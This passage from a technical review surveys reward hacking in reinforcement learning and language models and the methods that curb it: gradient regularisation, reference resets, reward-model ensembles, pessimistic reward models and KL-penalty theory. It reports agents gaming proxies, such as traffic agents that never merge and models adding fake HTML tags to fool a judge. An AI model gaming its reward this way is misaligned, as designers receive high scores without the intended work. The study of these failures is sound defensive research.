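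In five of the nine settings, true reward fell as capability rose, and in four of these it fell suddenly. In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Beyond a certain size, networks learned to stop their cars on the slip road and never merge. The cars on the motorway then drove faster, and because they outnumbered the stopped cars, the average speed rose even though the stopped cars never completed their journeys.

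Limiting the network's size would have prevented this, but the designer would have needed to know where to set the limit. Pan and colleagues chose a small or medium-sized trusted network for each proxy they used to test methods of detecting bad policies. For three proxies in the same merging task, these networks ranged from one layer of 4 units to two layers of 96. The researchers could check which policies were acceptable because they had the true reward. Because the drops are sudden, a designer who gradually enlarged the network and watched the proxy reward would get little warning.

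Limiting a network's size can also reduce true reward. In another Riverraid setting, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they earned more of both rewards. Some agents also earned a high proxy reward by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. Cobbe and colleagues likewise found that larger networks did better on new CoinRun levels.

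An agent's capability also depends on how long it trains and how precisely it can act, not just on the size of its network. With a Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, enlarging the network did not lower the true reward, but longer training eventually did. In a traffic task, letting the agent choose its acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. This fits the idea that some exploits need precise actions, and suggests that coarser control can sometimes be a simple safeguard.

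### The argument for flat optima

Gradient regularisation is a more targeted way to change the agent's training. The gradient of the expected reward gives the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the reward fastest, and its length gives the steepness of the climb. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking*, trained language models to maximise

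J(θ) − γ‖∇J(θ)‖²,

where J is the expected proxy reward, θ stands for the weights, ∇J is the gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, sharp or flat, but training moves in noisy steps and seldom stops exactly there. Suppose an exploit earns 12 − 50x² and the intended behaviour earns 10 − 0.5x², where x is the distance of the weights from the top of each peak. At x = 0.1, the exploit earns 11.5 and the intended behaviour earns almost 10. The slopes there are 10 and 0.1 in size, so with γ = 0.1 the penalties, γ times the squared slope, are 10 and 0.001. The exploit's net score drops to 1.5, while the intended behaviour's stays at almost 10.

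To apply the penalty, the researchers compute the gradient, move the weights a tiny distance along it, compute the gradient again with the same answers, and use the difference between the two gradients. In their experiments on competition mathematics, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the extra 90 milliseconds added little to the total time.

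Ackermann and colleagues argue that a flat peak is more trustworthy because small changes to the weights there barely lower the proxy reward. Those changes alter the agent's actions slightly, so small changes to the actions barely lower it either. The argument also assumes that similar actions have similar true rewards. If so, a proxy that gives two similar actions very different rewards must be wrong about at least one of them.

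They make the last step exact for a reward model that predicts which of two answers a judge will prefer. The model predicts a preference with probability σ(d), where d is the difference between the two rewards and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Suppose the true rewards of two similar answers differ by at most m, while the proxy rewards differ by more than K, and K is larger than m. If a share P of the answer pairs is like this, the reward model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

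2(σ(K) − σ(m))² P.

With m = 0.5, a judge prefers the better answer at most 62% of the time. With K = 3, the reward model predicts a probability of at least 95% for that preference, which is too high by at least 0.33. If 10% of pairs have this fault, the excess loss is at least 2 × 0.33² × 0.1, or about 0.02.

The proof also assumes that the agent draws a continuous action from a bell curve of fixed width and that the proxy reward changes smoothly. Language models choose from a list of words, and it is unclear what makes two answers similar. Ackermann and colleagues suggest similarity of meaning, but concede that the smoothness assumption may fail in mathematics, where changing one digit can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

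Research on image generators gives the premise some outside support. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that sharper rewards correlated with lower human preference (−0.80 and −0.67 for two reward models).

### Resetting the reference policy

Ackermann and colleagues first tested the idea indirectly. They used a KL penalty when training models to summarise Reddit posts, but replaced the reference policy with the current policy at regular intervals, usually every 200 steps, which they call a reference reset. As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a larger "gold" reward model supplied the true reward. After each reset the gradient rose sharply, then shrank once the reward had levelled off. As the gradient shrank, the sharpness of the peak and the reward model's loss on the agent's current answers also fell.

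The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary.

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets let the policy move further from its starting point, as a weaker penalty would, but they led to a much higher gold reward at a similar proxy reward. The comparison was between five rounds with a penalty of strength 0.3 and a single round at 0.06. In theory, both should end at the same policy, because k rounds at strength β are equivalent to one round at β/k if training reaches the best policy in every round. Gradually weakening the penalty during training also helped, but less than resets did.

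So the route training takes matters as well as the strength of the penalty. This is consistent with the flatness explanation but doesn't prove it, because a reset also changes other things, such as which policies the penalty keeps the agent close to.

### Gradient regularisation against a KL penalty

Ackermann and colleagues then dropped the KL penalty and used gradient regularisation alone, with three kinds of proxy reward:

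- For general instructions, a reward model trained on the preferences of GPT-4.1 Nano, with the same language model judging the final answers.
- For school mathematics, a program that checked the answer and its formatting.
- For the same mathematics problems, a small language model that compared the answer with the correct solution and scored it from 1 to 5, plus the formatting rewards.

The figures for instructions are win rates against reference answers, and those for mathematics are the share of test questions answered correctly. All the agents were Qwen 2.5 models.

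| Proxy reward | Model size | No regulariser | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Answer check | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Answer check | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
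| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The clearest case of reward hacking is in the last row. That model answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly before training and 1.9% after training without a regulariser. The researchers saw the smaller model add extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which caused the judge to give mistakenly high scores. Gradient regularisation prevented the collapse and beat the KL penalty by 12 points. It did not fully make up for the weak judge, since the same model reached 75.7% when a program checked the answers.

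With the answer check, a correct answer earned up to 2 points and formatting earned up to 3. Gradient regularisation gave slightly worse formatting and more correct answers. Ackermann and colleagues regard too much attention to formatting as a kind of reward hacking, although a model can collect both rewards in full without any exploit. They describe a result on competition problems in similar terms. Accuracy on the hardest fifth of question types fell from 15.2% at step 250 to 14.3% at step 1,000 without a regulariser, and rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with gradient regularisation. The fall looks more like poor learning than a degenerate strategy.

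The comparison with KL penalties is most reliable in the reward-model experiments, because the researchers tuned the penalty's strength there. When they repeated the procedure with three reward models for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty each time, by between 1.6 and 3.2 points. Reference resets won with the most accurate reward model, by 42.4% to 40.2%.

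The mathematics experiments reused cautious settings from the earlier runs for both penalties instead of tuning them. The KL penalty lowered the small model's score by 8 points with the answer check, where there was little to prevent, and barely improved it with the judge. A different KL strength might have worked better.

### Broad exploits

In the toy example with two peaks, the penalty drives the agent towards the exploit if the exploit is the broad peak and the intended behaviour is the sharp one, because their net scores are then about 12 and −0.5 respectively. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not rule out a flat region where the proxy is wrong. They warn that gradient regularisation could even cause reward hacking there, while the small gradient makes training look healthy. They had not seen this happen in their own experiments.

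In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt, and measured the true reward on problems without the loophole. Ordinary training reached a proxy reward of nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps, so the loophole evidently worked on most problems.

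| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions (rank 5) | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

Gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware minimisation, a related method that also favours flat optima, delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. These results come from a preliminary workshop paper that doesn't give the strength of the gradient penalty, so a stronger penalty might have delayed the collapse for longer.

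The method that worked, from Deng and colleagues, uses clean examples as extra information. They first train the model briefly on these examples and record the few directions in which its weights change most. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each update that lies along those directions. The clean examples indicate what the task is, which a penalty on steepness cannot do.

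Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a guarantee requires some such information. Suppose a verifier accepts answers A and B in two tasks, but only A is correct in the first and only B is correct in the second. Training produces the same rewards, gradients and weights in both tasks. A regulariser that makes B less likely therefore reduces errors in the first task but reduces correct answers in the second. No method that uses only the policy and the verifier's verdicts can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors in every such case without also losing correct answers. Such a method can still do well on average if real exploits tend to be sharp, which gradient regularisation relies on.

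The number of problems that share an error can also matter without any added regulariser. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a small network on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, the wrong answer made up 12.8% of the model's accepted answers, averaged over the problems. After training, it made up 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted for only one problem, and 16.0% when a single wrong answer was accepted for all of them.

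The network uses the same weights for every problem. If an answer earns no reward on 63 problems, training makes it less likely on those problems, and the shared weights make it less likely on the remaining one too. This does not happen if the answer earns a reward on every problem. When Li and colleagues gave each problem separate weights, the number of problems sharing an error made almost no difference.

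The rise to 16.0% is uncertain, because one of the ten runs collapsed and the median run ended slightly below the starting level. At three times the learning rate, the share of wrong answers rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. At very high learning rates, training amplified even the narrow errors. Still, training favoured broad errors over narrow ones at every learning rate where it converged.

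### Dropout and low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts how training can change a network. It freezes each large weight matrix, trains two thin matrices, and adds their product to the frozen one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Designers use LoRA mainly to save memory, but it might also keep an agent's policy from changing enough to find an exploit.

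*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) came closest to testing this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model against a reward model, using LoRA at rank 8, and had a group of language models compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The starting policy won 37.0% of comparisons. After training, it won 47.5% with a KL penalty, 48.2% without one, and 48.4% with heavy dropout and no KL penalty. An existing model trained with a KL penalty but without LoRA won 46.7%.

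Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA acts as a regulariser and makes the KL penalty unnecessary, but they lacked the resources to test this with a run that used neither. The low rank did not keep the policy close to its starting point. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew to about six times its level under the standard penalty. Across their runs, the win rate fell once the divergence became large, so overoptimisation was still possible at rank 8. Heavy dropout made no clear difference to the win rate, although the comparison was not designed to expose a particular exploit.

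A low rank may also be too mild a restriction. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an adapter of rank 32 reproduced the accuracy gains of full reinforcement learning while changing less than 0.5% of the weights. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a report that LoRA matches full training in reinforcement learning even at the lowest ranks. The restriction therefore sacrifices little performance, but if everything useful fits into a small update, a simple exploit probably does too.

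Experiments that vary the rank have not settled the matter. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) describes a single series of runs in which a model's accuracy in mathematics was stable at low ranks and collapsed at ranks of 128 and above, but it does not identify reward hacking as the cause. In *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026), a driving planner with a rank-128 adapter trained on reward veered further off course than one with a rank-4 adapter trained to copy a teacher, so the training signal may explain the difference better than the rank.

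Evidence on dropout is just as limited. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some of the grading criteria in the reward, not units in the agent's network. Neither these experiments nor the Atari ones with frozen reward models varied the strength of weight decay on an agent with a faulty reward while also measuring the true reward separately.

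## Experiments on regularising the learned reward

When the reward is a trained network, the designer can regularise that network instead of the agent. Supervised regularisers then serve their original purpose of improving predictions made from limited data.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reward models for language tasks usually learn from comparisons. A judge sees two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts the scores r(A) and r(B) into a prediction of that choice:

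probability that the judge picks A = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that the judge picks A 73% of the time. Training minimises the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the recorded choices. According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), the network is typically a fine-tuned language model with an extra linear layer that outputs a single number.

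The reward model is trained by ordinary supervised learning, so the designer can check it on held-out comparisons. The agent then searches for answers that score highly, and some of them do so because the reward model is wrong about them. Held-out accuracy does little to reveal these errors. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), swapping the chosen and rejected labels on 10% of the training comparisons lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. As the share of swapped labels rose from zero to half, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward grew from 0.16 to 0.39.

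Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed that training data only loosely determine a reward model's scores. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch, differing only in the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same task. The 25 resulting reward models had almost the same held-out accuracy. But when two models with different pretraining were used to pick the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. Their disagreements grew as an agent trained on one of them.

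### Ensembles

If reward models make different mistakes, a designer can train several and combine their scores. Suppose three reward models score three answers as follows.

| Answer | True reward | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.7 | 5 |
| Odd | 1 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 6.0 | 1 |
| Padded | 2 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7.7 | 7 |

Only model 1 overrates the odd answer, but its error is so large that ranking by the mean score still puts the odd answer above the good one. Ranking by the lowest score puts the odd answer last. All three models overrate the padded answer, perhaps because they all learned to reward length, and it ranks first under either rule. A third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. With a multiple of 0.5, the odd answer's score drops to about −14, but the padded answer's score drops by only 0.1 because the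 models give it similar scores.

Taking the lowest score from several reward models makes sense only if the models use the same scale. Bradley-Terry training does not guarantee this, because adding 10 to all of one model's scores for a prompt leaves its predicted preferences unchanged, yet that model would then almost never give the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair.

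Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested all three rules on ensembles of five reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. They trained the five models on the same 46,000 prompts, varying only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

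The first experiments used best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With n as high as 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. When the labels were noisy, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but taking the lowest score or penalising variance did not.

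Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. With PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, using the ensemble with the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but Coste and colleagues had to add a KL penalty towards the reference policy, with a coefficient of 0.01, to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a coefficient 20 times as large, 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

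Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with reward models trained on human comparisons. For best-of-n summaries of Reddit posts, they measured how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the starting policy. The win rate was 85.3% for the average single model, 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% for an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Reinforcement learning still produced overoptimisation in many runs with shared pretraining, and occasionally with separate pretraining. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons and probably shared some of the errors. Using a language model not trained on those comparisons as the judge revealed more reward hacking.

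They also found exploits that every member of the ensemble rewarded:

- An assistant trained for helpfulness began to write about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons had that format.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more of the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

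The different labels help explain why the two studies disagree. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so each model could fit the noise in its own way. The gold model's preferences were correct by definition. Human comparisons contain patterns that every model can learn. For example, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones, and training amplified that small preference for length. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases but may extrapolate in the same way far from their training data, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

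Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for the mean in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They average n reward models from independent training runs and consider the best policy for that average under a fixed KL penalty. As n grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all possible runs, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Moving from five models to 20 therefore halves the bound on the gap. If the average run is biased, the ensemble converges to the biased result, so using different random seeds can't remove an error that every run learns from the data.

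### One network instead of several

An ensemble multiplies the compute needed to score each answer. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses a single network with three output layers, each producing its own score. In its tests, this design reached a gold reward similar to that of three complete models. The members share almost all their weights, though, so they are even less likely than separate models to make different mistakes.

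Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained network and average their weights. It isn't obvious that this should work, because a network's output is not generally a linear function of its weights. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) explains that if the network's gradients stay roughly constant during the later part of training, a network with averaged weights behaves almost exactly like an ensemble with averaged outputs. In that case, averaging weights has the same weaknesses as taking the mean of the outputs. In the example with three models, it would pass the padded answer and might pass the odd one, and the designer could no longer check whether the models disagree.

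Montti, writing about the method for *Search Engine Journal*, quotes the paper's warning that the method does not remove every bias "inherent in the preference data". *Alignment Tampering* (2026) supports this warning, finding that reward models still favoured biased responses when weight averaging or either of two other methods was used to make them robust. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) tested a different kind of averaging, which combines a reward model with the network it started from, and found no benefit. The fully fine-tuned model predicted preferences best.

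### Regularising the hidden states

A reward model starts as a capable language model with a randomly initialised output layer. Early in training, errors from this layer can distort the hidden states, the internal values from which the network computes its output. The network may then lose general knowledge it needs to judge unfamiliar answers.

To prevent this, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original text-generating output layer beside the new one. Both layers read the same hidden states, and training minimises

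(1 − α) × comparison loss + α × text-generation loss.

In the simplest version, the second term trains the network to give a high probability to the text of the preferred answer. The hidden states must therefore remain useful for generating text as well as scoring it. The method needs only one reward model and no extra comparisons.

The table shows how accurately reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter network predicted preferences. Only the first of the three test sets resembles the training data. Label smoothing is a standard supervised regulariser that penalises overconfident predictions.

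| Training comparisons | Test set | No regulariser | Label smoothing | Ensemble of three | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Similar data | 72.1% | 71.5% | 72.8% | 73.2% |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 73.4% | 72.1% | 76.8% | 79.8% |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 71.2% | 71.2% | 73.7% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Similar data | 68.8% | 68.5% | 69.9% | 71.5% |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 68.8% | 72.2% | 78.7% |
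| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.9% | 71.1% | 73.0% |

Regularising the hidden states helped most on unfamiliar data, and helped more with 40,000 comparisons than with 400,000, as expected from a technique that reduces sampling error. Label smoothing gave no consistent benefit, so a regulariser from supervised learning does not necessarily help a reward model.

Yang and colleagues then used reward models trained on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model. In best-of-n sampling with 7-billion-parameter reward models, the gold score reached about 1.5 with the regulariser and 0.5 without it. Under PPO, the gold score for the ordinary reward models began to fall early in training while the proxy reward rose. With regularised hidden states, the two rose together. The method also remained effective when the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. As in the experiments of Coste and colleagues,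 the gold labels could not include a systematic mistake by human judges.

### Capping or squashing the reward

Bradley-Terry training only weakly constrains how large high scores get. If judges always prefer A to B, widening the gap between A's and B's scores from 5 to 10 lowers the loss on that pair by less than 0.007. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the error in a learned reward can therefore grow without limit even when the comparison loss is as low as possible. They suggest asking judges how strongly they prefer one answer to the other.

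A designer can also limit the scores after training the reward model, for example by replacing the score r with σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is the score of a reference answer. The new reward lies between 0 and 1 and equals the predicted probability that a judge would prefer the agent's answer to the reference answer.

Suppose r₀ is 0, an ordinary answer scores 1, a good answer scores 3, and an exploit scores 10. The squashed rewards are 0.73, 0.95 and just under 1. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference odds between two answers by e^(difference in reward/β). With the raw scores and β = 1, this multiplies the odds of the good answer over the ordinary one by about 7, and the odds of the exploit over the good answer by about 1,100. With the squashed rewards and β = 0.1, the factors are about 9 and 1.6. The policy still shifts towards good answers, but an exploit that is rare under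 the reference policy stays rare.

Squashing preserves the order of the scores, so an agent with no reference penalty would still choose the exploit. It also does nothing about an exploit that scores 3. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) is about changes of this kind to the reward model's output. "Shaping" here has a different meaning from the bonuses in the bicycle task. In earlier Atari experiments, agents exploited frozen reward models that had been trained with a penalty on large predicted rewards, which is a reason for some caution.

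### Pessimistic reward models

A pessimistic reward model gives low scores to answers that the data do not clearly support. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it against an opponent. The opponent draws 64 answers to each prompt and submits the one with the highest score. Training then lowers

(average score of submitted answers − average score of reference answers) + β × comparison loss,

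where β here sets the weight of the human comparisons. The first part pushes down whatever the reward model currently overrates, and the second stops it from pushing down answers that the comparisons support. VICE treated visited states as failures in a similar way, but this method has the comparisons as a counterweight.

Xu and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts and used a larger language model to compare their summaries with human-written ones. The table shows the win rates after PPO.

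| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse but the pessimistic one did not. Adding the penalty made the pessimistic model's result worse. The policy trained on the pessimistic model without a penalty had a divergence of 114 from the reference policy, compared with about 9 for the policy trained on the ordinary model with a penalty, so a large departure from the reference is not necessarily a sign of reward hacking. The best results for the two reward models differ by only 0.6 points, so on this task pessimism replaced the KL penalty without clearly improving on it.

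The advantage was larger on a second benchmark, where the model had to continue IMDB film reviews in a positive tone. The pessimistic method scored 98.3%, against 91.8% for an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. The same language model supplied the training labels and the final scores, so the labels could not misrepresent the goal. The method's theoretical guarantee also excludes that problem, because it assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward and that the data cover good policies. Both benchmarks used small models, and neither shows that a KL penalty is unnecessary when human judges make systematic mistakes.

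### Repairing the reward with new feedback

Ensembles, weight averaging, hidden-state regularisation and pessimism all reuse comparisons that the designer already has. They can reduce sampling error, but they cannot separate correct preferences from mistakes that judges make consistently, such as approving summaries that only look accurate. Squashing limits the influence of very high scores, whatever caused them, but does not correct the ranking of outputs.

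Correcting specification error requires information from outside the reward model. A designer who knows the flaw can supply this information. For example, *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model with two output layers, one of which learns the preference for length and is discarded before the agent trains. When the designer doesn't know the flaw, new feedback on the agent's behaviour can reveal it.

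*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts with a faulty hand-written reward and learns a correction to add to it. Each round has three steps:

1. An agent trains on the current reward.
2. A judge compares its episodes with those of a reference policy.
3. A network learns a correction that explains the judge's choices.

Two extra terms in the loss keep the correction small. If the original reward ranks a pair of episodes correctly, the first term keeps the correction for both near zero. If it ranks them wrongly, the second term favours lowering the reward of the worse episode over raising that of the better one. This suits the usual case of reward hacking, in which the proxy gives too much reward to bad behaviour.

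The paper tested the method on tomato watering, motorway traffic, insulin dosing and pandemic policy. Each round used 361 comparisons for each of the first two tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. The 361 comparisons required only 19 episodes of each policy, because every episode of one was compared with every episode of the other. After two rounds, the repaired reward led to better behaviour than any alternative in three of the four tasks, and matched the best alternative in traffic.

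These numbers are much smaller than the 40,000 to 400,000 comparisons in the accuracy tests of Yang and colleagues, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. The paper's own baseline, a reward learned from scratch, is a fairer comparison. In the tomato task, this baseline still had a serious flaw after 1,800 comparisons. It rewarded the agent for entering any cell with a tomato, so the agent stayed at one plant. The repair method had an advantage because it started from a hand-written reward that was partly right. When the researchers replaced that reward with a random network, the method no longer reached near-optimal performance.

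In the insulin task, training an agent on the repaired reward for much longer than in the repair rounds eventually lowered the true reward. A program made all the judgements using the true reward, with some random noise, so the experiments did not test judges who share the proxy's mistake. The method would probably preserve such a mistake, because its loss keeps the correction near zero wherever the judge and the original reward agree.

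## What penalties for leaving a reference policy can guarantee in theory

A reference penalty leaves the faulty reward in place, so it does not require the new feedback that repairing the reward would. The protection it gives depends on how the designer measures the agent's departure from the reference policy and on how badly the proxy overrates rare behaviour.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

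Suppose an agent produces a single output x with proxy reward R(x). Under a KL penalty of strength β towards a reference policy ρ, it maximises

Σ π(x) R(x) − β Σ π(x) ln( π(x) / ρ(x) ).

Since R(x) equals β ln e^(R(x)/β), the two sums combine into

−β Σ π(x) ln( π(x) / (ρ(x) e^(R(x)/β)) ).

The quantities ρ(x) e^(R(x)/β) are not probabilities, because they add up to some total Z instead of 1. Dividing them by Z gives a proper policy,

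π*(x) = ρ(x) e^(R(x)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π and π* are the same, so π* is the best policy. It makes each output more likely by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy reward.

In the earlier example with 1,000 outputs, 90 are good, 900 are poor, and 10 are worthless but get a proxy score of 10. If the reference policy picks among them at random, the formula gives the following results.

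| β | KL divergence | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 5.84 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 4.22 | 9.68 | 0.28 |

A moderate penalty more than triples the true reward, but a weak one leaves it lower than before training. Even the best setting, β ≈ 2.2, gives a true reward of only 1.61, while picking at random from the top 10% of outputs gives 4.5. The difference arises because the penalised policy weights outputs exponentially by score. At β ≈ 2.2, a good output with a score of 5 gets about 9.5 times the weight of a poor one, and a misjudged output with a score of 10 gets the square of that, about 90 times. Lowering β enough for the good outputs to clearly outweigh the 900 poor ones would increase the weight of the misjudged ones much more.

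The derivation does not refer to the true reward. The formula gives the highest proxy reward available at a given divergence, and showing that the true reward also improves requires an assumption about the proxy's errors.

### Errors with heavy tails

The scores in that example stop at 10. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked what happens when scores have no upper limit. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that for every a > 0, e^(ax) Pr(X > x) grows without limit as x increases. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

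Their main theorem is that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, then for any reward target and any KL divergence limit, some policy has an average proxy reward above the target and a KL divergence below the limit. They prove it first for distributions of reward, then for policies in settings where the return depends only on the final state, such as a language model scored on its finished answer.

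Suppose that under the reference policy the probability of a proxy reward above t is 1/t², for any t of at least 1. For a chosen t, a new policy raises that probability to 1/t, keeping relative probabilities the same among outputs that score above t and among the rest. The favoured outputs all score more than t, so the mean reward rises by at least about 1. The KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.006 at t = 1,000 and about 0.000013 at t = 1,000,000. If the new policy instead raises the probability to 100/t at t = 1,000,000, the mean reward rises by at least about 100, with a divergence of about 0.0017.

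This policy behaves like the reference nearly all the time and very rarely produces an output with an enormous proxy reward. If the true reward is light-tailed, a second theorem shows that a small KL divergence can change its mean only slightly. The agent then gets a huge proxy reward but hardly any more true reward than the reference policy, an outcome that Kwa and his co-authors call catastrophic Goodhart.

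The formula for π* also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. The total Z is then infinite for every β, so no best policy exists and the penalised score has no upper limit.

The theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that the true reward might rise along with the divergence. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. An agent that can no longer gain reward by diverging further could still make its rare exploits more extreme, and stay at the target by letting the quality of its ordinary answers slip.

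### Light tails and independence

Kwa and colleagues also give a favourable result. Let the proxy reward be V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. If V and X are light-tailed and independent under the reference policy, and V has no upper limit, then the true reward of the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

The factor e^((V+X)/β) splits into e^(V/β) times e^(X/β), so when the true reward V and the error X are independent, the best policy shifts V exactly as it would if there were no error. Weakening the penalty then always increases the true reward, so overoptimisation does not occur.

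The 1,000-output example lacks this independence, so its true reward collapses even though bounded errors have the lightest possible tails. A proxy can also fail when it is right on average at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has mean zero and variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, and the average true reward does not exceed 1 in the limit as selection becomes stricter.

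To find out which case applies in practice, the researchers measured the tails of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion weights and Starling, which has 7 billion. Scores for 16,000 answers written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. Scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens (words or parts of words) looked normal for the smaller model and were ambiguous for Starling. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers, but the chat model would almost never write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13.4 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

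These reward models therefore seem to be light-tailed, though the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. In earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, training against small reward models still lowered the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happened because error and quality are dependent. If so, real reward models would resemble the 1,000-output example more than the case covered by the favourable theorem.

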